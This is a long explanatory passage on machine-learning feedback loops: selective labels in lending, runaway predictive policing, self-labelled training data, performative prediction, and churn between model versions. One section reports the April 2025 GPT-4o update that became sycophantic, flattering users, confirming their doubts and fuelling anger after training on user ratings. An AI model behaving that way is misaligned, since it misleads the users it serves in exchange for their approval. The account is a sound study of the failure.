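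Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model whose parameters are as far from the right ones as the allowed range permits. In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one weight θ, between 0 and some maximum. It estimates the probability of repayment as 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0.

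If the training data included every applicant's outcome, the best weight θ would be 0, and the lender would accept everyone. But a lender that starts from any positive weight accepts only the applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. The example is extreme because the model uses one weight for both groups and has no constant, but it shows that the failure can occur without any change in the applicants' behaviour.

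Lenders traditionally work around missing outcomes with reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that these procedures fill in the outcomes of refused applicants, for instance by extrapolating from accepted ones or giving some of them more weight. The result depends on how well the accepted applicants represent the refused ones. The lender's only night-time borrowers on record came through the campaign, so extrapolating from them would produce 12% again.

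Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method that assigns each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and trains the model against the worst case in that range. The method derives the range from accepted applicants with similar features, assuming that a small difference in features can change the probability only slightly. They tested it in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. For refused applicants, the range narrowed to between 16% and 24% on average, and the resulting model came closer to one trained on every outcome than any rival did. A rival that reused accepted applicants from earlier rounds did almost exactly as well as one that used only the latest. The main test assumed that the lender knew how quickly repayment probabilities can change with the features, which a lender cannot learn from accepted loans alone.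 In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

Random acceptance also helps without any elaborate method. Suppose the lender accepts 5% of the night-time applicants it would otherwise refuse. Over six months, 75 of 1,500 would receive a loan and about three would default. If the true rate were still 12%, three or fewer defaults would occur less than 2% of the time, so even this small sample is informative. Adding the 75 loans to the old ones barely changes the estimate:

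(300 + 3) / (2,500 + 75) = 11.8%

But each randomly accepted applicant represents 20 who applied, so the lender should count each of these loans 20 times:

(300 + 60) / (2,500 + 1,500) = 9.0%

This is below the cut-off, and the refusals end. The drawback is that the lender knowingly makes some loans that its model rates as bad.

### The urn model of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers, but patrols find incidents only where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory.

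An urn contains balls marked A and B, for two areas of a city. Each day a police department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball with the same letter. The share of A balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes there the next day. Ideally, each area would receive patrols in proportion to its crime.

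Let nA and nB be the numbers of balls, and let rA and rB be the chances that a visit to each area uncovers an incident. On a day when the department adds a ball, the chance that it is an A ball is

nA × rA / (nA × rA + nB × rB)

If the areas have equal crime rates, the rates cancel and the chance is nA / (nA + nB), the current share of A balls. New balls therefore tend to reproduce the existing mixture, and the share has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. It fluctuates at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The final share is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting values of nA and nB. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

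A large stock of past records makes the result less random but not more accurate. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. An urn that started with those numbers would settle at about 62% for the first area, give or take 1.5 percentage points, even if both areas had the same amount of crime.

Suppose instead that the rates differ, and a visit to A uncovers an incident 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. A should then receive 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. From an even start, 47.6% of the new balls are A balls. But once A's share of patrols has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are A balls, because officers now visit A less often and each visit is still less likely to uncover an incident than a visit to B. A's share continues to fall, and the proof shows that it tends to zero with probability 1, so a difference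 of one percentage point sends all patrols to B in the long run.

Reaching the long-run result can take a very long time. The number of A balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of B balls. Ignoring chance, an urn that started with ten of each would need about 2.4 million recorded incidents before A's share fell to 25%. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old incidents. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using estimated rates of drug use of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day in the two Oakland areas, with each ball having a 1% chance of removal each day. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn moved towards sending every patrol there.

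### Residents' reports and a filter for discovered incidents

Police records also contain incidents that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let w be the weight of reports in the data and 1 − w the weight of discovered incidents, and suppose that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. The share x of A balls then settles where new balls arrive in the same proportion as those already in the urn:

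x = rA(w + (1 − w)x) / [rA(w + (1 − w)x) + rB(w + (1 − w)(1 − x))]

The terms with w alone are the reports, and those with 1 − w are the discoveries, which depend on how often officers visit. With rates of 10% and 11%, the solutions are:

| Weight of residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
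| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Residents' reports of crime prevent complete runaway feedback, and they nearly remove the error when they are weighted equally with officers' own discoveries. They do little once those discoveries dominate the data, as may happen with offences that residents seldom report. Their benefit also depends on the generous assumption that people in every area are equally ready to call the police. If they aren't, the reports themselves are misleading.

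The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some discovered incidents before they reach the model. The department keeps an incident from A with a probability equal to the share of B balls, and the reverse for B. If officers go to A on 90% of days, it drops 90% of the incidents they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then

- for A: x × rA × (1 − x)
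- for B: (1 − x) × rB × x

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both lines, so new balls arrive in the ratio rA to rB and the share converges to the correct value. When the data include residents' reports, the department filters only the discoveries and counts reports from the unvisited area in full.

The filter needs no access to the model's internals. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial system in which each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate for its area. They simulated 300 years, training the model each day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the true rates. With it, they fluctuated around the correct proportions but were still quite noisy. The simulations were based on Oakland records and surveys of drug use, and they do not measure what happened in any city that used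 the product.

Throwing away incidents wastes information. A department could instead keep them all and weight each one by the inverse of the chance of the visit, as the lender did when it counted each random loan 20 times. Both methods work only if every area has some chance of a visit. A lender with a strict cut-off gives some applicants no chance of a loan, and no weight can correct for outcomes that never occur. Valdrighi and colleagues suspect that this is why a method based on such weights broke down in their simulation.

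### Models that label their own training data

Decisions about where to patrol or whom to refuse determine which outcomes are recorded. A model can also supply the labels itself. For instance, people may accept the tags it suggests for their photographs, and a developer may later collect the tagged photographs as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a limit on how far such a process can drift.

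In each round of their set-up, the training set gains m examples with labels from people and k examples with labels from the current model. The developer then trains a new model on everything collected so far. The researchers follow one statistic, such as the share of pictures labelled "nurse". The calibration error δ is the largest difference that training introduces between this statistic in the training data and in the model's predictions. They prove that the model's statistic never differs from the original human value by more than

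(m + k) / m × δ

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the training data have come to overstate the share of nurses by g points. A model trained on them overstates it by up to g + δ. The new human labels have no error, so the data stop changing when

g = k / (m + k) × (g + δ)

which gives g = kδ / m. Adding the model's own δ gives the formula. With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels a round and a calibration error of 1 point, the data are at most 4 points off and the model at most 5, however many rounds follow. The proof assumes that the human labels are for a random sample of cases, that the cases themselves do not change, and that δ does not grow as data accumulate.

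A more accurate model can have a larger δ. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of hospital pictures are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate rule labels everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time, but it overstates the share of nurses by 33 points. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses is right only 56% of the time, but it keeps the share the same. Choosing the most likely label can therefore destabilise the data even though it is the best choice for each case.

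Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three experiments. In the first, they trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy improved by 1.6 points. When it supplied half, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy improved by 2.4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in dog labels.

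In the second experiment, a model described activities in photographs and the people taking part. For activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, the data showed 70% women overall, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as female. A calibration error of 20 points makes the bound useless, because it allows an overstatement of 100 points when the model supplies 80% of the labels. After 16 rounds the model labelled 97% as female, or 95% when people supplied half the new labels. For activities with a male majority, the share labelled female fell below 10%.

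In the third, a small language model from 2019 called GPT-2 completed sentences, and its completions made up 80% of the new training text. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable sentence, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model only, and the true value can be larger. The share of toxic text stayed at 14.5% with random choice and fell to 11.5% with the search, although 23% of the original text was toxic.

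Reject inference can create a loop of this kind, because the lender trains its next model on outcomes that a model has filled in. The bound is not guaranteed to hold there, because its proof requires a random sample and the lender observes real outcomes only for people it chose to accept.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In all these loops, the decisions change what is recorded but not the underlying facts. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. They give the example of a bank that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The extra cost makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries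 out an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

Acting on a prediction can make it either less or more likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can arrange follow-up care. If the care works, the patient does not return, and the prediction that prompted it turns out to be wrong. The other model predicts death. If doctors withdraw treatment because the predicted chance of survival is low, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction appears to have been right.

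Perdomo and colleagues describe the situation with a function D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining means finding the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average loss of θ′ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. The two can differ, as an example from the same paper shows. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event has probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the event.

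With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, each retraining changes θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ, giving 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25. For cases with X = +1, the stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal value of θ is 0.33. A model with that value predicts 83% when the event happens only 77% of the time, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions make outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict. A bank using the corresponding policy would lower its prediction error partly by driving risky borrowers into default.

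The main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges:

ε × β / γ < 1

ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, with the shift measured as the average distance that data points must move. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the initial distance. Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the theorem's assumptions allows cases in which retraining never settles.

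Decisions based on a cut-off can break the condition. Suppose a hospital phones patients whose predicted risk of returning exceeds 20%, and the calls reduce the risk for one group from 30% to 10%. The first model, trained before the calls began, predicts 30%, so the hospital calls. The next version learns from the results and predicts 10%, so the calls stop. The version after that predicts 30% again. No stable model exists, because a tiny change in the prediction around 20% causes a large jump in the outcome. The asthma rule for pneumonia patients is the first half of such a cycle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that these jumps commonly arise when people act on a threshold, as most lenders do.

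A stable model is not necessarily a good one. The hospital model that predicts deaths could be stable and perfectly calibrated while patients who might have lived continue to die. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak and the loss is well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces. Finding the optimal model is usually harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check stability from one model and its resulting data, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

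When a system strongly influences outcomes, it is harder to learn about people outside the training data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of job centres that offer training to people at high predicted risk of long unemployment. If the training works, it changes the outcomes that the next model learns from. The paper's guarantee on how well a model will transfer from the sample to the whole population weakens as a centre assigns more people to training. In the worst case, the model's predictions hold in the sample but fail in the wider population.

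### What retraining converges to when the influence is strong

The convergence condition covers only models whose influence is small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is large. He assumes that the average outcome for each kind of case has two parts:

average outcome = s + c × f

where f is the current model's prediction, c is the strength of the feedback, and s is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. For a video site that predicts how long people will watch, s might reflect the quality of a video, while c reflects the extra viewing that a video gets because the site displays it prominently.

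Suppose that developers retrain by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of d times the squared prediction. For each kind of case they choose the new prediction a to minimise

(a − average outcome)² + d × a²

Setting the slope to zero gives a = average outcome / (1 + d), so the update is

f(next) = (s + c × f) / (1 + d)

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by c / (1 + d), and retraining converges if that ratio is between −1 and 1. The table starts from a prediction of 0, with a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5:

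| Round | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 113 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 6,649 | 1.99 |

With the penalty, the predictions approach 2 instead of growing without limit. Developers normally add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it keeps the feedback from escalating.

The penalty also determines whether errors in the first model persist. In one example, two kinds of case have the same stable signal, but a shortcut leads the first model to predict 1 for one kind and 0 for the other. After ten rounds, the gap between the predictions grows from 1 to 58 without a penalty and shrinks to 0.06 with a penalty of 1. Retraining with a penalty can therefore remove a shortcut even when predictions based on it have been changing outcomes in ways that reinforce it.

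The final predictions rank cases correctly but are not accurate in absolute terms. In the example, the model settles on 2, but the average outcome at that point is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. A case with twice the signal still gets twice the prediction, which is enough for a site that sorts videos but not for a lender with a fixed cut-off of 10%. Hardt shows that a developer can recover the missing scale from three successive versions of the model. In the last column, the change from round 1 to round 2 is 0.75 times the change from round 0 to round 1, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + d gives the feedback strength of 1.5. This calculation fails if the signal or the feedback is changing.

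Even the ranking can be wrong when feedback differs between cases. With a signal of 1 and a penalty of 1, the score settles at 2 for a group with feedback of 1.5 and at 0.67 for a group with feedback of 0.5. The model would score the first group three times as high only because its own decisions affect that group more.

Hardt's model converges where the urn runs away because it fits the average outcome for each kind of case. Seeing more cases of one kind makes that estimate more precise but does not raise it. The urn counts incidents, and a count rises with the number of visits as well as with the crime rate. If the police recorded incidents per visit, they would find 10 per 100 visits in A and 11 in B however they divided the patrols, and could then send 47.6% of patrols to A. Using averages works only if every kind of case continues to appear in the data and the model is flexible enough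 to fit each kind separately. The lender's strict cut-off violates the first requirement, and the model with one weight for two groups of applicants violates the second.

The loop in which a model labels its own data fits the same pattern, with the human labels as the stable signal. If 20% of the labels in each round come from people and developers train only on that round's data, the gap between the model and the human labels shrinks by a fifth each time, provided that the model reproduces its training data exactly. If each round of training also adds an error of δ, the errors sum to

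δ × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5δ

which is Taori and Hashimoto's bound. Keeping all past data slows the recovery considerably. With constant additions, the gap then falls roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.2, so reducing it to a quarter takes around a thousand times as many rounds, against six or seven rounds in total when developers discard old data.

The stable signal is whatever part of the recorded outcome the model does not influence, and the mathematics does not guarantee that this is the quantity the system was built to measure. On a video site, it could be the appeal of a sensational title as easily as the quality of the video. In police data, it could be residents' willingness to call the police, and retraining would then converge on a model that predicts where calls come from.

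### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, shows how a system can learn from a signal that differs from its purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was more sycophantic. Its responses were geared towards pleasing users, whether by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive acts.

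OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

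If users' taste for agreement stays the same from one version to the next, it is a stable signal in Hardt's sense, and repeated training on ratings would move a model towards agreement. But the episode involved only one update, which also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

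OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as its training signal. In a trial with a small number of users, the new model did well on measures that included thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. Its results on the standard evaluations were also good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it.

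The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, and to holding back a model based on testers' judgement even when users rate it well.

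## Individual decisions that flip from one version to the next

An update can change the decisions about thousands of people while the model's overall accuracy hardly moves. Churn is the share of cases whose prediction differs between two successive versions of a model:

churn = (cases on which the two versions disagree) / (all cases)

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy that is replaced by one with 91%. If the new model corrects some old errors and makes no new ones, churn (the share of predictions that change) is 1%. If it corrects every old error but makes new errors on 9% of all cases, churn is 19%.

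Suppose the two versions each decide on 100,000 loan applications. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. Suppose also that each version's errors divide evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, so that both approve the same number of people. The middle column shows what happens if the new version is no more likely to err where the old one did than anywhere else:

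| Change in decision | Lowest churn | Unrelated errors | Highest churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to refusal, would have repaid | 0 | 4,050 | 4,500 |
| Approval to refusal, would have defaulted | 500 | 4,550 | 5,000 |
| Refusal to approval, would repay | 500 | 4,550 | 5,000 |
| Refusal to approval, would default | 0 | 4,050 | 4,500 |
| All changes | 1,000 | 17,200 | 19,000 |

A positive flip corrects an error and a negative flip introduces one, in the terms of *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). With only two possible decisions, every flip is one or the other, and the share of flips that are corrections is

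½ + (gain in accuracy) / (2 × churn)

In this example, all the flips are corrections when churn is 1%, but only 53% are when churn is 17.2%. At the higher rate, a changed decision is barely more likely to be right than the one it replaced.

### Many models that fit almost equally well

Churn arises partly because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. If h₀ is the best model found, the set contains every model h for which

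error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set give conflicting predictions for the same person. One of the lender's possible models might combine the debt ratio with the hour of application, and another might combine it with the type of device. Both could be equally accurate and still refuse different people.

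Training selects one model from the set, and a slight change in the data can make another model fit best. With neural networks, a different random seed can also change which model is selected, because it changes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how predictions change with the training data, using nine chemistry datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. They trained each network on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the original set and is the same size. On average, two such networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. In the three most unbalanced datasets, predictions flipped two to four times as often for members of the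 rarer class. These figures probably overstate how many predictions flip in a routine update, since two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original examples, while a lender that adds 1,000 loans to 10,000 keeps all the old ones.

Many different models can still agree on most individual cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. They used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 alternative scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models' weights varied considerably, but all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test data. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time.

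They also derived the lowest average agreement that any set of K models can have. If the models are wrong on an average share L of cases, and K × L is a whole number, the limit is

1 − 2 × K × L × (1 − L) / (K − 1)

Agreement among 78 models that are each wrong about roughly 35% of people could be as low as 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their restrictions may have helped, particularly the rule that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. When the models disagreed about a person, that person's score was usually close to the cut-off.

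### Anticipating which decisions will flip

If decisions about the same people tend to change with both the choice of model and the choice of data, developers can identify many of those people before an update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this on three datasets, which record whether people earn over $50,000, whether credit card customers default, and whether lenders granted mortgages. They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds and flagged every test case on which the networks disagreed. They then compared a network trained on all the data with one trained on a random 95% of it (a small update) or a random half (a large one).

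| Dataset | Cases | Flagged in advance | Churn, small update | Share of flips flagged | Churn, large update | Share of flips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16,256 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 244,107 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

At these rates, developers would flag 5,300 of 100,000 credit card customers. A small update would change 2,900 predictions, about 2,500 of them for flagged customers, so more than half of the flagged customers would keep their old prediction. After a large update, over half of the changed predictions would be for customers who were not flagged. The updates were random samples of the same data, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when the link between features and outcomes has changed.

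Watson-Daniels and colleagues repeated the tests with a type of network that estimates its own uncertainty by taking account of how far a case lies from the training examples. This network was no more stable. The share of cases with conflicting predictions rose to between 10% and 14%, and churn after a large update was between 6.7% and 12%. But its uncertainty estimates were a good guide to which of its own predictions would flip, and the cases it flagged as uncertain included 81% to 91% of the flips after a small update. For the ordinary network, the link between uncertainty and flips varied with the dataset, and the second network's probabilities were a poor guide to which of the ordinary network's predictions would flip.

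The measure of uncertainty was p(1 − p), which is highest when the predicted probability, p, is 50%. A lender with a cut-off of 10% would need a different measure, because its decisions are least stable for applicants with a predicted risk near 10%.

Developers can also train one extra model on another sample and look for cases where the two models disagree. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked cases this way, the top 30% contained between 48% and 83% of the flips across ten retrainings. A small set of models can be enough to measure multiplicity. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set closely approximated the disagreement among roughly two million decision trees.

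### Keeping the new model close to the old one

The most direct way to reduce churn is to train the new model to imitate its predecessor, a form of distillation. In the method of Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, each training example has the target

λ × recorded label + (1 − λ) × old model's prediction

where λ is between 0 and 1. They prove that this is approximately equivalent to minimising the loss under a limit on churn, with churn measured by how far the predicted probabilities move. Under such a limit, the best possible model predicts

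λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × old prediction

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) compared this with ordinary retraining in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*. On the income data, negative flips fell from 2.78% of cases to 1.26% with no loss of accuracy.

The formula also implies that a model may keep its predecessor's shortcuts. The lender's old model predicts a 12% risk for night-time applicants, but their true risk is now 4%. With λ = 0.1, the next three versions would predict 11.2%, 10.5% and 9.8%, even if the lender trained each one only on new loans and knew every applicant's outcome. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender would keep refusing these applicants for two more versions. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

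Experiments on distillation more generally have had mixed results. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that distillation can make the new model (the student) rely more on spurious features. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes a face classifier that was roughly fair across racial groups when trained alone but became unfair after imitating a more accurate, biased teacher. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), however, distillation did not increase reliance on a shortcut the researchers had planted. These studies concern separate teachers and students, not successive versions of a model in use. Lee and colleagues studied a closer case and found that methods that protect earlier learning tended to carry over more bias, but they did not measure churn.

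Another method penalises new errors only where the old model was right. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) gives the loss on each example as

L + λ × L if the old model was right, and L if it was wrong

The method may strengthen a shortcut even though it does not protect old mistakes. If the old model relied on a shortcut, the examples it got right are mostly from the majority group, so the penalty gives that group even more weight. Just Train Twice does the reverse. In the earlier case of 950 majority and 50 minority examples, setting λ to 1 would raise the point at which the shortcut stops growing from 2.94 to ln(1,900/50), or 3.64. This too is an inference. In the paper's own experiments, the penalty helped only to some extent when the new data contained wrong labels.

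Developers can also combine the two versions after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, set each weight to a value between its old and new ones. This reduced negative flips without losing the new model's gain in accuracy, and the result is a single model that takes no more compute to run. If the lender's old model had a weight of 1.19 on the hour and the new one a weight of 0, the midpoint would be about 0.6. Half the weight on the shortcut would remain, and the predicted risk at night would be 7%.

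Adam and colleagues instead keep both versions and choose between them for each case. The simplest form uses the new model's answer only if the new model is more confident than the old one. Another form also requires the new model to have been more confident on average during its training. That form reduced negative flips on the income data to 0.71%, compared with 1.34% for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Every prediction requires running both models. The system also uses the old model more often, which prevents some corrections, and positive flips decreased by about as much as negative ones.

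If the lender used whichever model was more confident, it would always use the lower predicted risk when both predictions were below 50%. It would immediately stop refusing night-time applicants, but if another group's risk rose from 4% to 12%, it would keep using the old prediction of 4%. Adam and colleagues assume that old and new data come from the same distribution, so their results do not cover either case.

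Bagging reduces churn without using the old model. Developers train several models on different bootstrap samples and average their predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging five networks trained this way reduced flips by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy, but required five times the computation. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample gave no consistent reduction, although such ensembles worked well for Adam and colleagues. The results may differ because Prastalo and Jablonka drew a new sample for each version, while Adam and colleagues added new data to the old, so more of the churn in the latter study came from random seeds.

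Bagging does not specifically preserve the previous model's shortcuts, but it also does not remove a shortcut that appears in every sample. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that "low churn is not correctness", because a model can be consistently wrong.

### When a flip wrongs the person affected

Suppose the lender would have approved an applicant in May but refuses the same application in June, after an update. One view is that this is unfair even if the new model is slightly more accurate overall, because nothing about the applicant has changed and an equally good model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that such a person may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective, and that the inconsistency makes decisions harder to contest. People affected by such systems often regard the arbitrariness as unfair,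 according to research cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026).

The objection is stronger when people act on a system's earlier output. Singh and Castillo describe a prisoner who is assessed by one version and later by another. If the second version gives less weight to education or treatment, the prisoner's progress may not lower the score. A flip can also harm the people who use a model. Adam and colleagues point out that users learn which cases a model handles well, and a new error on one of those cases makes that knowledge less reliable.

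The opposing position is that nobody is entitled to have the old model's mistakes preserved. A flip helps an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused, and a lender that suppresses churn may refuse that person again. Ending the refusals of night-time applicants would also count as churn. On this view, a flip is acceptable if the new decision is better justified than the old one.

Both positions are right about some flips, but the lender usually cannot tell at the time of the decision whether a particular flip is a correction. It can estimate how likely that is. If accuracy is unchanged, only half the flips are corrections, so the lender has little basis for telling an applicant that the new answer is better. If the new data show that a specific correlation has ended, as with the hour of application, the lender can give a reason for the change.

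For the remaining doubtful cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the acceptable models produces. This follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test data, the policy wrongly labelled 27.8% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43.0% for single models fitted for accuracy alone. It missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0% for the single models. Part of the benefit probably came from a shortage of recent non-reoffenders in the training data, which would lead single models to overestimate the risk.

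Singh and Castillo defend the policy for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the individual. A lender that approved everyone whom at least one good model approved would also wrongly refuse fewer applicants, but it would have more defaults.

Flips in a model's output matter less if the people making the final decision disregard them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, points out that research on multiplicity has rarely tested whether they do.

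## Why a changing model is harder to audit than fixed rules

An applicant approved by a lender in May and refused in June might ask an auditor which rule the lender applied each time and why it changed. If the lender used a written debt limit, the auditor could compare the May and June versions of that rule. Auditing a learned model that the lender refits every month involves four separate difficulties, only some of which arise because the model is learned.

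### Four difficulties

An auditor may be unable to read a model's rule from its parameters. The model that uses only the hour is easy to interpret because it has one weight, 1.19. In a neural network, the hour acts through thousands of weights, and its effect depends on the applicant's other features. This difficulty comes from learning, but some learned models avoid it, such as the pneumonia model with readable curves.

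An auditor who cannot work out a system's behaviour from its rule has to estimate it by testing cases. An auditor who has the debt limit and a list of applicants can count how many men and women the lender would refuse. If the auditor can only query the model, estimating the statistical parity gap to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence can take about 4,800 queries per group, and halving the margin takes four times as many. An auditor who has the whole model can run it on every past applicant, but still cannot be sure how it will treat an unusual future one.

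The system may also change during or after an audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a comprehensive audit can take several months. A lender that retrains monthly would replace its model several times before the auditor finished. Written rules that people edit present the same difficulty, because it comes from change rather than from learning.

Finally, the cause of a change may lie in the data, the code or the environment. Suppose the lender refused 20% of applicants in May and 26% in June, after an update. An auditor who has both versions and both months' applications can run each version on each month:

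| | May applicants | June applicants |
|---|---|---|
| May model | 20% | 23% |
| June model | 22% | 26% |

Applying the May model to the June applicants raises the refusal rate by 3 points, and then switching to the June model adds another 3. Switching the model first adds 2 points, and the new applicants then add 4, so 1 point of the increase occurs only when both change.

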